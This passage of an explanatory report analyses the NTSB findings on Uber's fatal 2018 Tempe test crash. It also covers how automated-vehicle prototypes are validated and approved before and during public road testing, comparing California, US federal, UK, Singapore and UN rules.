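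Yet the board also ruled out the supervisor's driving experience and her knowledge of the ADS as factors. She had completed three weeks of training, including closed-course work, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. According to the NTSB, she had 152 hours of automated driving experience. More training on the software's abilities and limits would probably not have prevented the crash, because she failed to pay attention.

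An attentive supervisor would very likely have done better. The NTSB estimates that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of impact. The board calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That limit seems cautious, because the board appears to have subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one at constant speed. If the car needed 21 metres to stop under full braking, it could have travelled another 53 metres first, giving the supervisor about 2.7 seconds to begin full braking.

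The board's evidence on visibility is less precise. Video from the car shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night judged visibility to be much better than the video suggests. A police officer spotted a colleague, who was standing in for the woman, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. However, the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver at 44 mph might have noticed her later.

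*The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* starts from the premise that every prototype has defects. On that premise, a software error in a test car is normal and a death means that supervision has failed, so the supervisor's inattention can be treated as the main failure. The NTSB accepted the premise, at least in part. It expected an unfinished ADS to fail and said that the risk depended on the safeguards around it.

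This argument is persuasive for defects that nobody could reasonably have found before road testing, but much less so for a system that was not designed to expect jaywalkers, on a route where the company's own staff routinely met them. A company that expects failures also has reason to keep independent safeguards, and Uber had removed two. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a concurring statement. He thought Uber's management had been complacent, as well as the supervisor, because the company had dropped the second person when everything seemed to be going well.

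An attentive supervisor would probably have prevented this crash, and so would Volvo's braking system or software that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. The software repair would have been more dependable than the supervisor because it doesn't rely on each driver staying alert on every shift.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with changes to the software, the crew and the company's oversight.

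| | March 2018 | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Location and top speed | Five routes around Tempe, among other cities, up to 45 mph | A one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, up to 25 mph |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No crossing goal | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Earlier positions after a label change | Discarded | Kept |
| Emergency braking by the ADS | Withheld for one second, and not used merely to soften a crash | No delay, and also used to soften a crash |
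| Volvo's warning and braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Attention monitoring | Recordings that managers rarely reviewed | An immediate chime and a report to a manager |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to ten hours | Up to four hours, with a break after two |

Some of these changes show that the original problems had practical solutions. To use Volvo's braking, for example, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command would take priority. This took at most nine months, while all road testing was halted.

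Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This was a large improvement, but Uber's engineers knew this case in detail when they made the repairs, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians.

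Uber reported that removing action suppression caused no increase in false emergency braking, though this was at no more than 25 mph. The lower speed was also valuable, because the car could stop from 25 mph in about 11 metres under the new limits, compared with 41 metres from 44 mph under the old ones.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, which is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive supervisors, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. It also asked the association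 of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

None of these recommendations sets a test that an ADS must pass. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as the board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019) acknowledged that a "vision test" for such a system would be hard to develop. But the board had already told the Department of Transportation in 2018 that road testing could not demonstrate safety, and that developers needed to define system safety before starting road tests.

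### Crash records from later programmes

Sumwalt said the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies doing similar tests. He also described four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which Tesla's Autopilot was engaged, three of them fatal. Autopilot was a Level 2 system supervised by ordinary owners, so these were not prototype tests, but they show a manufacturer relying on the driver to make up for the system's limits.

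After a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot in Williston, Florida, the board had recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that these limits did not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, under very similar circumstances. Traffic could cross the car's path on both roads, and Tesla had stated in its own guidance that Autopilot was for roads without cross traffic.

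In the 2025 Tesla robotaxi crashes described earlier, the monitors sat in the passenger seat, with no steering wheel or pedals in front of them. They would have to take over differently from a supervisor in the driver's seat, so response times measured at the wheel may not apply to them.

Uber's earlier crash record shows how little can be learned from such counts. Of its 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes most of them as minor rear-end collisions. In two others, somebody vandalised a stationary car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one, it hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, and in the other, the supervisor steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

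The day before the Tempe crash, that list would have shown mostly other people's mistakes and no collision with a pedestrian. It would not have shown that the software discarded an object's earlier positions and withheld braking in emergencies, or that a supervisor might be watching television. Arizona could not have learned these things from its own records either. According to IEEE Spectrum, state bodies told investigators that they had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

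A count of crashes in monitored robotaxis also leaves out failures that a monitor corrected in time and those that ended harmlessly by luck. To find out why a reported crash happened, investigators need to know when the ADS detected the other road user, what path it predicted, when it began to brake, and where the monitor was looking. The NTSB could reconstruct the fatal Tempe crash because it obtained those records afterwards.

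## Deciding when a vehicle may enter public roads

Before a prototype's first road test, somebody has to decide whether its results from the bench, the simulator and the track are good enough. This decision is a stage gate, meaning the vehicle must meet a set of criteria before testing moves to the next stage. The company should write the criteria before it sees the results, because people who have worked for months towards a launch date can usually find a reason why a failed run doesn't count.

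### Setting the criteria

A company can work backwards from the risk it is prepared to impose on other road users. Suppose the imaginary company with 20 test cars adopts the pizza-delivery standard and allows one uncorrected failure per 500,000 miles. In closed-course drills, its supervisors have corrected 150 silent failures in a row, so by the rule of three they miss fewer than about 1 in 50. The ADS may then have one hazardous failure per 10,000 miles, because

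1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1/500,000.

The company shouldn't use that figure as it stands. Supervisors expect trouble in a drill, so they may miss more failures on the road than they do in drills. The simulator may also fail to reproduce some of the car's failures. If it could be missing nine out of ten, the company needs a simulated rate of no more than one failure per 100,000 miles. The drills cover only correctable failures, so they leave out any that happen too fast for anyone to correct. One of these per million miles would use up half the allowance.

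The criteria might then look like this. The numbers are only examples.

| Evidence | Example of a criterion | If the car or crew misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | The car obeys the brake pedal within 0.2 seconds, even with the ADS computer frozen | Engineers repair the override, and the car stays off the road |
| Simulation | At most one hazardous failure per 100,000 miles, after weighting each scenario by how often it occurs | Engineers repair the software or take the scenario out of the ODD |
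| Track | No failure in 30 runs of each critical scenario, and braking no later than in the simulator | Engineers find the cause and start the count again |
| Supervisors | 150 silent failures corrected in drills without a miss | The company retrains them or chooses slower roads |

Good results in one row should not make up for bad results in another. Even if a company's supervisors perform very well in drills, the drills don't measure how often they will be needed.

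The first operational design domain (ODD) should cover a small area and low speeds, like the one-mile loop that Uber used when it resumed testing. At 30 km/h, an alert supervisor who needs two seconds to respond can stop the vehicle in 22 metres, about half the distance needed at 50 km/h. Engineers can also simulate every junction on a short loop, which they could never do for a city.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules it adopted in 2026, forbids testing on public roads until the manufacturer has tested the vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate each intended ODD "as closely as practicable". The manufacturer must also have reasonably determined that the vehicles are safe to operate in each ODD. The rules don't specify a number of test runs or a pass mark.

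Some known faults will remain after the tests. The company can repair a fault, keep the car out of situations where it occurs, or tell supervisors how to deal with it, but it should rely on supervisors only if they have managed that situation in drills. It also has to describe the fault precisely enough for supervisors to know when to brake. For example, it should tell them that the car may miss a single cone after dark and should already be slowing 60 metres away, rather than just that it is poor at roadworks.

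The company should decide in advance when it will stop testing. Some events should halt the whole fleet at once, such as an override that doesn't work or a hazardous failure that the supervisor missed. For failures that supervisors correct, a limit on the number per week is more useful. If the company expects one hazardous failure per 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives 20,000 miles in a five-day week should have about two. If the company pauses testing whenever the count reaches six in a week, it will pause about one week in 60 even when the expected rate is correct. If the true rate is five times the expected rate, it has a 93% chance of pausing in the first week.

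Finally, someone has to sign the approval. In California, a person with authority to bind the manufacturer signs the documents that identify the test vehicles, under penalty of perjury, and the manufacturer must state which ADS software version each vehicle carries. Within the company, one person should sign for the vehicle and another for the supervisors, because the evidence is different and few people can judge both. Neither should be able to override the other's refusal or have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

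### One software update

The company approves one version of the software and may use that version for only a few weeks. Suppose engineers change the tracking software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. Uber made this repair after the Tempe crash, but it can also cause the software to carry positions over from one object to another. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van just as a cyclist comes out, the software may join the two tracks, predict a path into the car's lane and brake hard although nobody is entering it.

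The engineers start with unit tests of the changed code and then replay old recordings, including those that led to the repair. On the hardware-in-the-loop bench, they check that the longer histories don't slow the car's computers. In simulation, they run the entire fixed set of scenarios, because tracking affects almost every manoeuvre, and then search for new failures. They can skip the bench tests of lidar range if they show that the update didn't affect the lidar. Checking that the override still works takes a few minutes, so they should do it after every update.

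On the track, they repeat the van test 30 times at each of the three dummy speeds, which takes about two days at 50 runs a day. They also need runs in which braking would be wrong, such as one with a dummy walking along the pavement. Shadow mode can supply many more of these ordinary situations. Suppose the old software brakes hard without reason once every 2,000 miles, or about ten times in the fleet's 20,000 miles a week. If the new version would have done so 30 times in the same traffic, it goes back to the engineers, even though it passed every pedestrian test.

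Before they drive, supervisors need to know that the changed car should brake earlier for people who cross away from a crosswalk, that it may brake for people who aren't crossing, and that nobody has yet tested the repair at night. A briefing that only announced better pedestrian tracking might encourage them to relax. If the car now normally starts braking at a different distance, they should experience this on a closed course first.

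The company might then put the update in two of its cars. They would drive only 2,000 miles in a week, too few to measure a rate of one failure per 10,000 miles but enough to reveal a fault that occurs on most trips.

A car should sometimes return to the track even if nobody has changed its driving software. New sensors, brakes or steering parts are obvious reasons to retest. So is a plan to drive faster or in different weather, because the braking distances and detection times that engineers measured no longer apply. A road failure that the simulator cannot reproduce is a less obvious reason, but probably the most important one.

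Regulators may not see the evidence a company uses to approve a software update. In California, the holder of a driverless testing permit must apply to modify it for seven kinds of change, including a new type of road, a new area, different hours and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For most light vehicles, the company must also have driven at least 25,000 supervised miles throughout the operational design domain (ODD). A software update is not on the list unless it brings one of those changes. An update can therefore make a car drive much worse on the same streets, and the company's own checks may be the only ones it has to pass.

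### From the road back to the simulator

The four stages form a loop. For example, if a test car's software loses track of a man pulling a wheelchair backwards off a kerb and the supervisor brakes, the company can warn other crews the same day and keep its cars off that street. Engineers then rebuild the event in the simulator. If the simulated car fails too, they vary the speeds, angles and clothing to find how far the fault extends.

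If the simulated car passes, the simulator is missing something, and the engineers have to doubt every earlier result with similar pedestrians. They need to find out what is missing before they trust a repair tested in simulation. Whether the simulated car passes or fails, they stage the event on the track with a dummy, change the software and test it on variations of the event that they held back. Instructors can use the same event as a drill.

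This loop is the only practical way to fill gaps in the scenario library, such as the quarter of reviewed collisions that Waymo's library did not cover. *Testing and type approval*, from the vehicle simulation and testing standards organisation ASAM, describes using road tests, monitoring of vehicles in service and the scenario catalogue together to search for unknown dangerous scenarios.

Engineers can also use road records to estimate how incomplete the library is. Suppose supervisors intervene 200 times in a month, and engineers sort the interventions by type of situation and find that 12 types occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, puts the chance that the next intervention will be of a type not yet seen at about 12 in 200, or 6%. If this share isn't falling from month to month, the company has little reason to enlarge the ODD.

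Road driving also shows how often each situation really occurs, so engineers can correct the frequencies in the failure-rate sum.

### What governments require before a test

A government can add its own approval step after the company's. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), issued on 28 April, requires companies to test with a supervisor, then without one, before starting commercial service. Even for a supervised test, the application must describe the company's safety case, with evidence on malfunctions, the limits of the intended design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also explain how it handles failed tests.

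At the federal level, the NTSB asked for mandatory safety self-assessments after the Tempe crash, but NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter that March. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. He promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement. NHTSA requires crash reports but does not require companies to report the tests they ran beforehand. California asks for copies of the crash reports, using the June 2025 version of the federal order.

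In Britain, a company can test a supervised prototype without a special permit if it insures the vehicle, obeys ordinary road law and has a driver or operator ready to take control. Under the government's code of practice for trials, which is not law, the company should also test on closed roads or a track and prepare a safety case. BSI, the national standards body, has published a document on trial safety and safety cases (PAS 1881) and a separate one on the people who supervise (PAS 1884).

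Singapore's Land Transport Authority requires a prototype vehicle to pass a driving assessment on a closed circuit before allowing it on public roads with a safety operator.

| | What the vehicle needs | What the supervisor needs | Who checks before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Controlled tests for each ODD, and a safety case | A seat behind the wheel, a licence for three years, no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten, and the company's training | The state reviews the application and may consult outside experts |
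| US federal policy, as stated in 2020 | A voluntary self-assessment on 12 safety topics | No topic of its own in the self-assessment | No federal approval |
| United Kingdom | Closed-road or track tests and a safety case, under a non-statutory code | Training and readiness to take control, from inside or outside the vehicle | Mainly the company |
| Singapore | A pass on a closed circuit | Training and readiness to take control | The transport authority |

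California's rules for supervisors resemble AVSC's but usefully add that training must match the supervisor's experience to the technical maturity of the system. California's rules set no minimum hours and do not require drills with silent failures. An official can therefore check a supervisor's driving record in detail without learning how quickly they would notice that the car had failed to detect a cyclist.

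Officials should learn more from California's new reports on system failures. Each month, a company must report every time a supervisor took over because of such a failure, even if the company's own simulator predicts that no crash would have followed.

But the definition in the California DMV's rules refers to a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. If a working detector misses a person in a dark coat, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Officials could reasonably reject that argument, because the definition also covers degraded performance. They still won't learn of a failure that the supervisor missed unless the car crashed.

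### Approving a finished vehicle

An official who permits a prototype test knows that the ADS will sometimes fail, and has to judge whether the car, supervisor and route are safe enough together. Approving a finished vehicle is a different decision, because the official has to judge whether the ADS is safe enough without a supervisor and whether the manufacturer can look after it for years. Britain has a separate authorisation for finished vehicles under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

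The UN's new rules apply to finished vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June, and they require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley on the January draft, explains that the manufacturer must make a safety case rather than reach one fixed score.

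The assessment method has six parts: a scenario catalogue, simulation, track tests, tests in real traffic, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. For example, the catalogue supplies a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the manufacturer simulates thousands of variations. Assessors can have a few of these repeated on a track to see whether the real car brakes where the simulated one did. A drive in traffic shows how the car behaves around people whose actions were not planned for the test. The auditors examine how the company finds and repairs faults, and once the vehicles are in service, the company has to report how they perform.

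ASAM says some questions need several parts at once. For example, whether test results are trustworthy depends on simulation, track and road results together. The drafters also tightened the rules on simulation shortly before the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, an amendment of 10 June requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

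Monitoring was controversial while experts were preparing the method. GlobalAutoRegs' *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022) includes minutes of a May 2023 meeting at which the carmakers' association, OICA, complained about the amount of reporting. OICA said manufacturers did not hold some of the data, such as the number of people injured in a crash, which the emergency services would know. Canada's expert replied that consumers expected certainty, and the European Commission's expert compared the reporting with normal practice in aviation. The carmakers' objection about injury data was reasonable, but only the manufacturer can know what the software detected before a crash.

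The rules exist in two legal forms, one under a 1958 agreement and one under a 1998 agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved in another member country without further controls. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the 1958 version as Regulation 185. The United States, Canada and China, which are outside the 1958 agreement, voted with ten other countries to add the same rules to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

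UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but a UN official told AFP that they would take effect in January 2027. New regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect after about six months, which fits the later date. If that date is right, nobody can approve a vehicle under Regulation 185 before 2027.

A European Commission proposal of 2 October, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would add a requirement that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. This is sensible because an update can put the same fault into thousands of cars overnight.

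National rules for prototypes are still needed because the UN method includes tests in real traffic. A manufacturer therefore has to operate an unapproved vehicle safely on public roads before it can complete the evidence for approval.

### Who should check the evidence

In all these systems, most of the evidence comes from the company that wants to run the test. Defenders of self-declaration argue that the company's engineers understand the software best and can assess an update within days, while an outside reviewer might need months. Companies also worry about revealing their designs. NHTSA also argued that a compulsory report is of little use to the regulator if experts do not agree on how to judge the evidence.

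Critics reply that the company gains from a launch and chooses which results to present. Its engineers may be so used to a design that they no longer question it. An outsider reading about Uber's one-second braking delay would probably have asked what happened when a pedestrian appeared at short range. Independent tests also make a company's good results more believable, as Thatcham's track test did for Volvo's simulation.

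An outside reviewer does not need to repeat every test. Suppose a company submits 1,000 test results as passes, and a reviewer picks 30 at random to run again. If 10% of the claimed passes are wrong, the reviewer has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. A small check is therefore likely to catch widespread errors but can easily miss rare ones. Reviewers should also add some scenarios of their own, because if they look only at those the company chose, they will miss problems the company did not think to test for.

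NHTSA's argument was a fair objection to a federal pass mark in 2020, but a weaker reason not to collect the reports, since a regulator can learn a lot by comparing 20 companies' evidence without scoring it. That reason is even weaker now that the United States has voted for UN rules that require a safety case and an audited safety management system. Those rules are for finished vehicles, but they show that governments agree on much of what to ask for.

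Mandatory submission with an independent check of a sample seems the best compromise for prototypes. California comes close, although its rules allow the department to consult outside experts without requiring it to.

### Removing the supervisor

When the supervisor leaves, nobody in the car corrects hazardous failures. The imaginary company allowed one hazardous failure per 10,000 miles because supervisors would catch 49 out of 50. To keep the public's risk the same without them, it has to reduce the rate to one per 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 1.5 million supervised miles in which no supervisor had to prevent a crash.

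Before applying for a driverless testing permit in California, a company must drive 50,000 supervised miles throughout the operational design domain (ODD) with an ordinary light vehicle, or 500,000 with a heavy truck, of which up to 400,000 may be outside the state. It must also report the previous year's collisions, system failures and hard braking events. A car whose safety driver had to intervene once every 50,000 miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing the light-vehicle minimum without an intervention. The mileage rule can keep out a car that has barely driven in the ODD, but it can't show that the car is safe, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the safety case.

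The car must now handle faults that it could hand to the person at the wheel during supervised testing, so the track tests need to include those faults with nobody taking over. Under California's rules, the company must describe how the ADS reaches a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, and how the car comes to a controlled stop if that process fails. Stopping isn't always enough, because a car stopped in a fast lane is a hazard. Each month, companies must report every case in which a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and someone had to drive or retrieve it.

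Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they are a poor substitute for a supervisor when something goes wrong suddenly. California requires companies to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. Even a remote driver who watches continuously sees the road after a delay and may lose the connection. The state therefore asks for the average and maximum delay, a backup communications network and a plan for losing the connection.

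Some companies move the supervisor to the passenger seat first, as Tesla did in Austin. California requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, so a car with a supervisor only in the passenger seat would need a driverless permit there. This seems right, because that supervisor has no steering wheel.

The California DMV can also reverse a company's move to driverless operation. The company must keep its supervised testing permit for as long as it holds a driverless one, and the DMV can shrink its fleet, restrict its roads or hours, or order it to put a test driver back in the car.
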